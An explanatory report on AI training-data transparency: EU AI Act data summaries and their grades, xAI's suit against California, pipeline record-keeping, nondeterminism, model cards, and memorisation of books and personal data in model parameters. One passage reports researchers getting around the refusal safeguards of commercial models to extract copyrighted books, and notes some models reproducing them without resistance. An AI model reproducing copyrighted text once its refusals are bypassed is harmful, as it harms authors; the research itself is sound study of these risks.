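Some of the questions require little detail. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act training transparency* that providers report the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle range is 10,000 times the bottom. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, providers can also disclose less about licensed data, although only the provider and the seller know what such data contain.

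The Commission could enforce this duty only from 2 August 2026, a year after it took effect for new models. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of global annual revenue, whichever is greater.

These laws came as voluntary disclosure was getting worse. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average was 40 in the December 2025 edition, down from 58 in 2024, though the two years aren't fully comparable because the later edition added companies and changed some questions. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Communication researcher Will Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency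 Mandates Hide* that training data remained one of the most opaque areas.

### How good the European summaries are

Blankvoort and colleagues built a method for grading the European summaries. They searched the literature on the quality of documentation and data, kept seven of 54 papers, and chose six criteria. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up the transparency grade. Accessibility and comprehension make up the usefulness grade, which reflects whether someone such as a copyright holder can find, understand and act on the summary. The researchers divided the criteria into 242 checks, 46 of them on crawled data.

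*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five training data summaries by 12 January 2026. Apertus, an open model from the Swiss AI Initiative, got straight A's, and only the summary for Microsoft's Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none, five months after the duty to publish them took effect. OpenAI and Google had offered very brief descriptions in other documents, which Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* judged far less detailed than the template requires. Cost is a poor excuse for the large companies, since small teams of researchers had managed to comply.

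The number of summaries grew quickly once enforcement was close. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, counted 39 by 7 August in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December and now includes summaries from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The quality of the summaries has not kept up with their number. Of the 64 with grades, 46 got a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 got a D+ or worse for usefulness.

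| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

The lab explained the low grades in its August review. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but didn't say which version. Each version covers a different period, so nobody can look up which pages were used without knowing the version. The template includes a question about which domains the provider crawled, but the lab found no provider that named specific websites. Some, including Mistral, also didn't name their crawlers, although a website owner needs a crawler's name to block it. Anthropic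 wrote that "some data" dated from before a certain point. Microsoft wrote that it "may" filter illegal content in a certain way, so it is unclear whether it did so for the model in question.

The lab also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but have none, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This list is preliminary, and the rules leave room for dispute. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna, and Sol may not need its own if it is a modest variation on Luna.

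Even a top grade is limited evidence, because it measures the quality of the summary and not its accuracy. An outsider can notice that a summary is vague or contradicts itself, but cannot compare it with the data used to train the model. WilmerHale notes that the Commission will not audit the content either, although it can act on complaints and on alerts from its scientific panel. A provider that left out an embarrassing source and described the rest clearly could therefore score well. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) treats enforcement as one of three gaps in such policies, and uses the history of nutrition labels to show how hard it is. Training data is even harder to check than food, which a laboratory can buy and test.

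### Trade secrets and xAI's suit against California

Developers defend vague summaries mainly by arguing that details would help their competitors. Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument in a suit against California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked a federal judge to suspend AB 2013 during the case. The company claims that the sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. It argues that forcing it to publish these takes its property without compensation and compels it to speak. It also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague because it doesn't define "dataset" or how general a "high-level summary" may be.

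xAI's motion gives the example of a developer that trains on legal texts from a less obvious source, such as the website Justia, while its rivals use only the courts' own websites. If the rivals learn of the source, they can copy it and the advantage disappears. This is plausible, and it applies with more force to sources that took real effort to find or assemble. xAI adds that consumers gain little in return, because they care about how well a model performs, not about what it learned from.

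Judge Jesus Bernal refused the request in early March 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he accepted that training data could in theory be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown its own datasets or methods to be unusually sensitive compared with its competitors'. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals". The Justia example fits that description because it concerns what developers in general might do. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the judge ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not on whether the law is constitutional.

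xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises the brief it filed in July in support of the law. The Institute argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that make companies publish accurate information about their products, and that AB 2013 meets it. A group of AI researchers and policy organisations also backed the state. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes their warning that undisclosed training data can conceal personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination. Contamination means that test questions were in the training data, so the model may score well by recalling the answers. This undercuts xAI's point about consumers, because they can't interpret a performance score without knowing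 whether the model had already seen the test.

At the hearing on 18 November 2026, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's case and cited recent decisions in which their own court upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*). The court had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The duty to publish remains in force, and the lower-court case is on hold.

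California's lawyers argue that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to give up. California may well win the case with this argument, but the more general the descriptions are, the less anyone can check with them. xAI has posted a limited disclosure that it says reveals no trade secrets.

The conflict is sharpest for public disclosure. A regulator or court-appointed expert could inspect the full record under a duty of confidentiality, as already happens in lawsuits over training data. In its motion, xAI cites a protective order in a case against OpenAI as proof that the information is valuable, but the order also shows that a court can let the opposing side examine such material without giving it to competitors. Confidential inspection would be more informative than a public summary for most purposes, except when people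 want to find out whether their own work or data was used.

### What a list of datasets leaves out

Orr argues that even a full list of sources would reveal little about why they were chosen, and that people need the reasons in order to contest the choice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own crawlers, for instance, but outsiders don't know how these crawlers find and prioritise pages. Research on crawlers shows that these methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from established institutions. An accurate list of the resulting domains would not show which pages the crawler never reached.

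Orr also distrusts the documents themselves, because people build datasets through trial and error and improvised decisions, then write up the process as an orderly sequence of steps. An earlier interview study with dataset creators, Orr (2024), likewise found that datasets reflect the personal judgments and trade-offs their creators make under technical and organisational constraints.

He is right about errors that selection hides. A list for the lender's model would describe the data as "40,000 past loans", which is accurate, but readers would have no reason to suspect that managers had interviewed some of the borrowers. A list for the pneumonia model would have described the data as "hospital patients with pneumonia", without mentioning the intensive care that explained the asthma rule.

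But not everyone needs the reasons. An illustrator who wants to know whether a developer used her drawings needs an accurate list of sources, which today's summaries rarely provide. Orr's argument therefore justifies asking for more than lists, but it doesn't justify accepting vague ones. Engineers also have to record each choice when they make it, including the options they rejected, because if they write down their reasons only when a regulator asks, they will produce the same tidy story that Orr objects to.

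## Can engineers retrace the processing steps?

A pipeline is the sequence of steps from raw data to a delivered output. Engineers can retrace the whole pipeline of a small scoring model if they saved the right records at the time. A language model's pipeline is harder to retrace because several companies may each hold part of the record and the same question can produce different answers. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that anyone understands the result.

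### From raw data to a decision

The lender's pipeline has eight steps: cleaning, labelling, splitting, building input variables, training, tuning, setting the threshold and delivery. Each involves choices that can affect who gets a loan.

Cleaning removes or corrects faulty entries. Suppose an engineer assumes that any count of more than four enquiries is a typing error and replaces it with four. An applicant with nine real enquiries, no late payments and a 12-year-old account then scores 1.4 and gets the loan, although the true count would give a score of −1.1. An auditor could find this rule in the cleaning script, ideally next to the number of entries it changed.

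Labelling marks each past loan as repaid or defaulted. If the lender counts every loan in good standing after 12 months as repaid, a borrower who defaults in month 14 becomes an example of a good risk. The record of this step is a written definition of the label, with the date someone checked each loan.

Engineers then split the data into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, on which they measure its performance. A random split can put loans to the same borrower in both sets, while a split by borrower keeps them in one set. A saved list of the loans in each set shows which method the engineers used.

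The system computes the input variables L, Y and E from raw entries. The refused applicant's oldest open account is five years old, but suppose she closed a ten-year-old account last month. With the same weights, counting closed accounts would raise her score from 0 to 1, enough for approval. Engineers can tell whether closed accounts were counted only from the code that computes the variable.

In training, the engineer chooses the step size and when to stop. Stopping early leaves the parameters closer to their arbitrary starting values, so the training log should include those values along with the step size, the stopping point and the software versions. Tuning means training several versions with different settings and keeping the best one. A stricter penalty on large weights, for example, might shrink the deduction for a late payment from 1.0 to 0.6. Engineers should list every version,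 including the rejected ones, and compare them on data outside the test set.

The threshold reflects a business judgment. Approving loans only when z is at least 1, which corresponds to a repayment chance of at least 73 percent, makes sense if a default costs about 2.7 times as much as a repaid loan earns. At a threshold of 0, the refused applicant would get her loan. The record of this judgment is a dated decision with the cost estimate and the name of the person who approved it.

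A sound model can still produce wrong scores if the live system sends it incorrect inputs. If the system sends the account age in months instead of years, the model receives 60 instead of 5 for a five-year-old account, and the applicant's score jumps from 0 to 11. The engineer would find the error by comparing a log of the values the model received with the training table.

PyKale's *Process transparency* separates four levels of such information. For the threshold, these are the value itself, the procedure for choosing it, the people accountable for it, and whether the choice followed the relevant standards. An engineer debugging the system may need only the value, but a regulator will probably want all four.

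### The record of one refusal

To reconstruct a single decision, an investigator needs the state of the whole system at that moment. For the refused applicant, the record could look like this, again with invented details:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 May 2026, 10:32:07 UTC |
| Input as received | One late payment; oldest open account dated 14 May 2021; two enquiries; one closed account |
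| Values sent to the model | L = 1, Y = 5, E = 2 |
| Data version | Training table 7, 40,000 loans, with file fingerprint |
| Code version | Cleaning and input code 3.2; training code 2.1; scoring code 1.8 |
| Parameters | Constant 1.0; weights −1.0, 0.2 and −0.5 |
| Score | z = 0, or 50 percent |
| Threshold | z ≥ 1, in force since 1 March 2026 |
| Model's result | Refuse |
| Human override | None; loan officer confirmed the refusal at 11:05 |

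Anyone can recompute the score from the values and the parameters. The input as received also shows the closed account that the input code ignored, which is missing from the values. An engineer can use the data and code versions to trace how training arrived at −0.5 for an enquiry.

If a loan officer refuses someone who scored 1.4 and the system stores the final decision without an override entry, engineers may search the model for a fault that isn't there.

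A file fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing the file changes the code, so a later reader can check that the table is still the one the lender used. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends taking fingerprints at several points as data moves between organisations. A fingerprint can reveal later changes to a file, but not whether its entries were correct to begin with.

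### Leakage

Some mistakes in a pipeline make the model look better than it is. One is leakage, where information from the test set or from the future enters training. Suppose the lender's table includes the number of calls from its debt collectors. Collectors call people who miss payments, so a model with this input predicts the outcome of old loans almost perfectly. New applicants have received no calls, so the input is useless for assessing them.

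Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types of leakage in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Four involve poor separation between training and test data, where researchers have no test set, process both sets together, use both to choose input variables, or leave duplicates across the two. If a lender copied its rare defaults to balance the data and only then split it, copies of the same loan would probably end up on both sides. A fifth type is an illegitimate input, such as the collectors' calls. In the remaining three, the test set doesn't match the claim because it contains data older than the training data, shares people with the training set, or is an unrepresentative sample.

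Their survey found 22 papers reporting leakage across 17 fields, with 294 affected studies. They considered this a lower bound, since most of the reviews they drew on were based only on the text of the studies, not the underlying code. By May 2024, a running list by the same researchers, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 papers, 30 fields and 648 affected studies. The list grows whenever someone examines another field, so the increase doesn't prove that leakage became more common. The totals also don't give an overall error rate. The share of affected studies varies widely between reviews, from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in one on legal research. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a more recent review of cancer biomarkers, still describes leakage as a recurring problem but doesn't count cases.

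Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on predicting civil wars. Four papers in leading journals claimed that complex models far outperformed logistic regression. All four contained leakage, and once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. One paper had filled in missing values using the training and test data together.

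Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore propose a form with 21 questions, in which researchers must argue that their model is free of leakage. The form should help honest researchers catch their own mistakes, but outsiders still need the code and data to check the answers.

### Data cascades

Other early mistakes stay hidden until the system is in use. In *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) use the term "data cascade" for a series of later harms set off by a problem with the data. Between May and July 2020, they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on applications such as cancer detection, road safety and credit. Of these, 92 percent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent two or more in a project.

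The most common cause (54.7 percent) was that the physical world was messier than the training data. For example, engineers had used clean images to train models that detect eye disease, and specks of dust then made the models fail. Such problems could take two to three years to appear. The next most common causes were a lack of expertise in the field of application (43.4 percent), conflicting incentives between engineers and the people collecting the data (32.1 percent), and poor documentation between organisations (20.8 percent). One medical robotics project lost four months of collected data because information about the data was missing and the format had changed.

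One interviewee who worked on credit assessment described training labels taken from insurers' past decisions to accept or reject claims, and estimated that 10 to 15 percent of them were wrong and could not be corrected afterwards. A perfect record of the pipeline would show where these labels came from, but not which ones to change. Good notes can still save a dataset. Another team diagnosed a fault with the help of a note about the time of a lunch break.

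These percentages come from practitioners' own accounts, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts. The interviews also predate the widespread use of chatbots, so the percentages describe past projects and are little evidence of how often cascades occur in today's language model projects.

### Repeating a run is not understanding it

With complete records, an engineer can run the training again and check whether it produces the same parameters. This tests the records well but reveals little about the model. A pipeline with data leakage, for example, gives the same inflated accuracy every time. The pneumonia researchers could have retrained their neural networks exactly without learning how asthma affected the networks' predictions.

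In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026) try to narrow this gap. A requirement such as "the model must be interpretable" is hard to check, so they replace it with requirements that an engineer can check easily. The pipeline must save the training data, the test data, every preprocessing step and the resulting formula.

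They first tried this on a linear regression with one input. Following the saved records in a spreadsheet, they removed empty entries, rescaled the input and fitted a line whose formula matched the original model's. They then tried a classifier that predicts whether a person has a high income. They could not work through this model directly, so they saved examples of changes in age, education or working hours that would alter the prediction, and used these examples to map which inputs lead to which result.

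The proposal helps check that engineers kept the right records, but it doesn't really verify interpretability. The team could follow the regression because it was a straight line, but the same records would not make a large language model's calculation readable. Recording the steps was also awkward because the software had no proper place for preprocessing steps, so the team had to store them as model parameters, which they acknowledge is incorrect.

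Even accurate records may be useless to a loan officer, who has no time to read thousands of entries about file versions. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo and Guha, 2025) presents a chatbot that answers questions about a system using its provenance records. For six types of user, its answers averaged 4.2 to 5 out of 5 for correctness and 3 to 4 for depth. But language models played the users and another language model scored the answers, so the experiment provides little evidence that the chatbot would help real people understand more.

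### Why identical inputs can give different outputs

Unlike the lending formula, a language model often gives different outputs for the same input, partly by design. The software usually draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, so the answer should never vary.

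A language model can produce different texts from the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at this setting. The model generated 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts, the most frequent of which appeared only 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

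The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Such differences are normally tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Once one token differs, the model continues from a different text and the answers diverge.

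Thinking Machines found that the same request can get different answers mainly because of how servers batch requests. A server handles several users' requests together, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. Each answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is, which no user can see or control. Many engineers had blamed processors that finish their parallel work in an unpredictable order.

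The researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order stays the same for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. However, the rewritten operations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62 percent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a later implementation cut the slowdown to about 34 percent.

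Faults are easier to reproduce when a system gives the same answer to the same question each time, although this doesn't make the answers more accurate. Unless the provider offers a mode with repeatable answers, an investigator cannot confirm what the system answered by sending the question again. The log has to contain the answer itself. It should also include the hardware and software versions, because a change in either can alter the results of even repeatable calculations.

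### The longer pipeline of a language model

Suppose the lender adds a chatbot that explains refusals to customers. Its pipeline starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text. The developer decides, for instance, how much text to take from each source, so to retrace this step, engineers need the dataset versions, the filtering code and the order in which the model processed the text.

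In later training stages, the model learns from example answers and from scores given by people or programs. If human raters prefer confident answers, the model may learn to sound surer than it should. To trace this, an engineer would need the ratings, the instructions to the raters and the code that turned ratings into training scores. Copies of the parameters saved between stages would help the engineer find out when the behaviour appeared.

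Rounding can also affect this training. In one Thinking Machines experiment, small numerical differences between the program that generated answers and the program that updated the model made training collapse partway through unless the researchers corrected for them. LMSYS reports fully repeatable training of this kind with an 8-billion-parameter model. Kimi K3 is 350 times as large, and repeating its training just to check the records would be extremely expensive.

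More steps follow each time a customer asks a question. The lender may give the chatbot hidden instructions. An instruction not to mention credit enquiries, for example, would leave the refused applicant with an incomplete explanation. The system may also retrieve documents, and if it retrieved an old credit policy with a threshold of 0, it would tell her that she qualified. It may also make tool calls, which are requests to other software, and if it looks up the wrong application number, it will explain somebody else's refusal.

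For each answer, the lender should therefore save the model version, the settings, the full text that the model received, the documents and their versions, every tool call with its result, and the final answer. With these records, an engineer can often find the source of a wrong answer without understanding the model. For example, an outdated policy would be visible in the text the model received. But the lender probably doesn't have the training records, and the developer may never see the lender's documents. Tracing a fault across both companies requires a contract that gives investigators access to the records of both.

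### What model cards and system cards contain

Developers publish some of this information in model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. Researchers proposed the format in 2018. A system card covers the whole product, including the software and safeguards around the model. Sidhpurwala and colleagues compare the model to an engine, which needs a chassis and steering to go anywhere.

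System cards usually describe a system's intended use, its model and data, evaluation results, and known limitations. In 2025, OpenAI's cards covered capabilities, safety tests and outside evaluations, while Anthropic's also covered attacks that hide instructions in the material a model reads. Meta had 22 cards for general readers about systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. The companies follow no common structure, which makes their products hard to compare. People write the cards by hand in formats that software can't easily check.

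*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compiled 43 documentation requirements from ethics guidelines and existing formats, then examined ten model cards. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and none explained how the developer would keep it accurate over time. Explainability, fairness and users' ability to make their own choices also received little attention. Ten cards are a small sample, but earlier studies had praised five of them, so typical cards are unlikely to be much better.

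Engineers also cannot reconstruct a decision from a model card. The card describes the model in general, often with average results, and does not include the refused applicant's inputs or the threshold used on the day she applied.

### Technical documentation and logs under the AI Act

The AI Act requires more detail than most model cards provide, though mainly for the benefit of authorities. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers must prepare technical documentation before selling these systems or putting them into use, and keep it up to date.

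Annex IV of the Act lists what the technical documentation must contain. Providers must describe the system's purpose, versions, architecture and general logic, along with the main design choices and the reasons for them. They must document where the training data came from, how they selected, labelled and cleaned it, and how they trained and tested the model. The responsible people must date and sign the test reports. Providers must also document performance limits, human oversight, risk management, cybersecurity and changes over the system's lifetime. These requirements cover most of the lender's pipeline, including the reasons for design choices, which a list of datasets would leave out.

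Annex XI sets a shorter list for general-purpose models, such as the one behind the lender's chatbot. It includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the training methods, the data and its origin, the computing power and the energy consumption. The provider must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request but doesn't have to publish it.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in operation. The article lists specific entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

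A credit-scoring provider has to work out which events serve those purposes. A log of times, scores and error messages might be enough, but nobody could use it to reconstruct the decision to refuse the applicant unless it also recorded the inputs, the model version and the threshold in force.

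## Where is the data stored, and does the trained model contain it?

The lender keeps data about its borrowers and applicants in at least five places. In four of them, engineers can find a person's entries and handle them like any other file. The fifth is the model's parameters, and regulators and courts disagree about whether these contain data at all.

### Five places where data persists

| Place | Who can inspect it | How to correct or delete an entry |
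|---|---|---|
| Raw datasets | Engineers with access; borrowers can ask for their own data | The lender changes the entry, but copies at credit bureaus remain |
| Derived variables | Engineers who have the code that computes them | The lender recomputes them from the corrected raw data |
| Backups | A few administrators | Usually nobody edits them; the entry disappears when the backup expires |
| Logs of use | Engineers and auditors; chatbot users can usually see their own chats | The lender adds a dated correction or deletes the entry |
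| Parameters | Anyone with the model file can read the numbers, but not whose data shaped them | Engineers retrain the model or try to approximate this |

Suppose a past borrower proves that a late payment on her record never happened. An engineer can quickly correct the raw file, but the training table still includes the late payment until someone recomputes the table. If a disk fails and the lender restores an old backup, the false entry returns unless the lender keeps a list of corrections and reapplies them. The log of her original application should keep the wrong value next to the correction, because the model received that wrong value.

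The borrower can't make any of these changes herself. The GDPR gives people rights to see, correct and in some cases erase data about them, but the lender has to find the data first. This is easy in a table sorted by account number. The developer of a language model would have to search trillions of tokens for a name that many people may share.

### How much the parameters have room for

The lending formula has four parameters. At 32 bits each, they take up 128 bits, far too few to record even whether each of the 40,000 past borrowers repaid. The formula can therefore hold only what many loans have in common.

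A small change can make the model hold data about one person. Suppose the lender gives every postcode its own weight, starting at zero, and one postcode has a single past borrower. Only her loan changes that weight, so it ends up positive if she repaid and negative if she defaulted. Anyone who knows where she lived can read from the model whether she repaid. Some other types of model, such as those that score an applicant by looking up the most similar past borrowers, store training examples by design.

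A large language model has much more room. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 70 billion parameters and takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. *The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, so the file is as large as half a million books of that length. But 15 trillion tokens of web text, at roughly four characters each, take up 60 terabytes, more than 400 times the size of the model. Even compressed to a tenth of its size, the text would not fit. A model like this can store some of its training data word for word, but not all of it.

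### Measuring memorisation by extraction

A model has memorised a training example when its parameters store the example in a form that someone can recover. The usual evidence is extraction, in which a model receives the start of a training passage and produces the rest. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, explain that extraction shows storage because the researcher supplies only the opening, so the continuation must come from the parameters. Failing to extract a passage doesn't show that the model hasn't memorised it, because there may be a way to extract it that nobody has found.

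The standard test takes 100 tokens of training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. Language models usually draw their tokens at random, so Cooper and colleagues calculate how likely the exact continuation is. They multiply the probabilities of its 50 tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each probability is calculated as if the model had produced all the earlier tokens correctly. The product shrinks quickly, so even if the model gives every correct token a 90 percent chance, p is only about 0.5 percent. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1 percent, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. To reach this, the model must give the correct tokens a geometric mean probability of about 87 percent, which is very high for ordinary prose, where many continuations are possible.

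A model that predicts English well might still reach the threshold by luck, so the researchers also tested Llama models on books that the models could not have memorised. These books came out in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In one of these books, the most likely continuation had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. The threshold therefore seems strict enough to rule out lucky predictions, and the results probably understate how much the models have memorised.

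### Which books the models have memorised

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on 14 models whose weights anyone can download, using 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They started a new passage every ten characters, which gave roughly 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*, and calculated how much of each book's text lay in continuations that could be extracted from a model.

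The table compares the first *Harry Potter* book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its use of his work. It gives the share of each book that a model reproduces with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
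| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim*. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced only about 0.6 percent across random passages from Books3, yet it had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. An author may therefore not be able to tell from an average whether the model contains her book.

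The researchers also tried to generate *Harry Potter* in one go. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and had the software search for the most likely continuation instead of drawing tokens at random. The model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, so the program inserted the next chapter heading. The model generated everything else. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

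### Why repetition and size increase memorisation

Each time a passage appears in training, the procedure shifts the parameters to make that passage more likely. The same effect appears on a small scale in the lending model, where one correction for the borrower who unexpectedly repaid raised her predicted chance of repaying from 50 to 54 percent. Ten corrections in a row for the same loan would raise it to about 76 percent.

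In the lending model, this would also distort other borrowers' scores, because all the scores depend on the same four parameters. Corrections for other loans would soon push the weights back. A larger model can more easily fit one passage without making its predictions for others much worse, so the fit can persist. This explains the general pattern, but nobody fully understands why a model memorises one passage and not another.

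Cooper and colleagues found signs of both effects. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete passages from the King James Bible and a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, which appear all over the internet. Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more than the 8-billion-parameter version.

How much a model memorises depends on more than its size. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 49 percent of *The Alchemist*, while the similarly large DeepSeek V1 67B and Qwen 2.5 72B reproduced about 4 and 6 percent. Newer Llama models also tended to memorise more than older ones of similar size. Developers' choices affect memorisation, including whether they remove duplicates from the training data.

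### Extraction from commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filter its answers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested these safeguards by trying to extract 13 books from four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more.

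Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied. In single runs, the researchers extracted 76.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Gemini and 70.3 percent from Grok, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. Claude then produced almost entire books, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter.

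Most attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10 percent or less. The researchers also chose mainly books that Llama was known to have memorised and used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the companies. All four models are from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. But the experiment shows that a model's refusal to reproduce a text is poor evidence about what its parameters contain, since the same model may produce the text when someone asks differently.

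### Do parameters contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, the GDPR may apply to the model file as well as to the training data and the answers. *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), argues that language models do not store personal data.

The authority mainly argues that the tokens into which a model splits text do not refer to people. The name Mia Müller, for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model's parameters record only how such pieces tend to combine, such as that "ller" often follows "Mü". An IP address or a vehicle identification number, by contrast, is meant to identify a particular device or car. The Danish authority took a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report that contains only aggregate results.

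Hamburg also doubts that extraction changes this. A model may produce a true statement about someone by coincidence. Under European case law, data count as personal only if someone can identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort, and the authority thinks extraction attacks may be unlawful and take disproportionate effort. It dismisses a research team's estimate that one attack cost only 200 dollars, because the estimate left out the expertise, the time, and the work of comparing the answers with nine terabytes of text.

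Hamburg therefore concludes that if a chatbot gives false information about someone, that person can demand access to the chatbot's inputs and outputs, or their correction or erasure, but cannot make these demands about the model. It also concludes that a company may use a model whose developer trained it unlawfully.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, came to a different conclusion in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) states that information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, even if it no longer looks like the original. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. It is anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data about anyone in the training set is insignificant, whether people examine the model directly or only ask it questions, taking into account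 all means they are reasonably likely to use.

Whether a trained model contains personal data depends on the circumstances. A model that anyone can download needs to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can reach. A model that imitates a particular person's voice can never be anonymous. The developer also has to document its safeguards and tests. If a regulator can't confirm from this documentation that the safeguards work, the developer may have breached the GDPR's accountability rule.

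The EDPB has the better argument. Hamburg's point about tokens would also apply to an ordinary text file, which stores a name as a series of numbers that stand for letters. No single letter refers to Mia Müller either, because the information lies in the order of the letters, and Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce the order of the words in an entire novel. The control experiments with new books also make it very unlikely that the model reproduces long passages by coincidence.

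Hamburg's argument about effort is stronger, though weaker than it was in 2024, because Gemini and Grok reproduced text without an attack. A private person's address probably appears far less often in the training data than *Harry Potter*, so a model is less likely to memorise it. Results for famous books show that parameters can store text, but they don't show how much personal data a given model contains.

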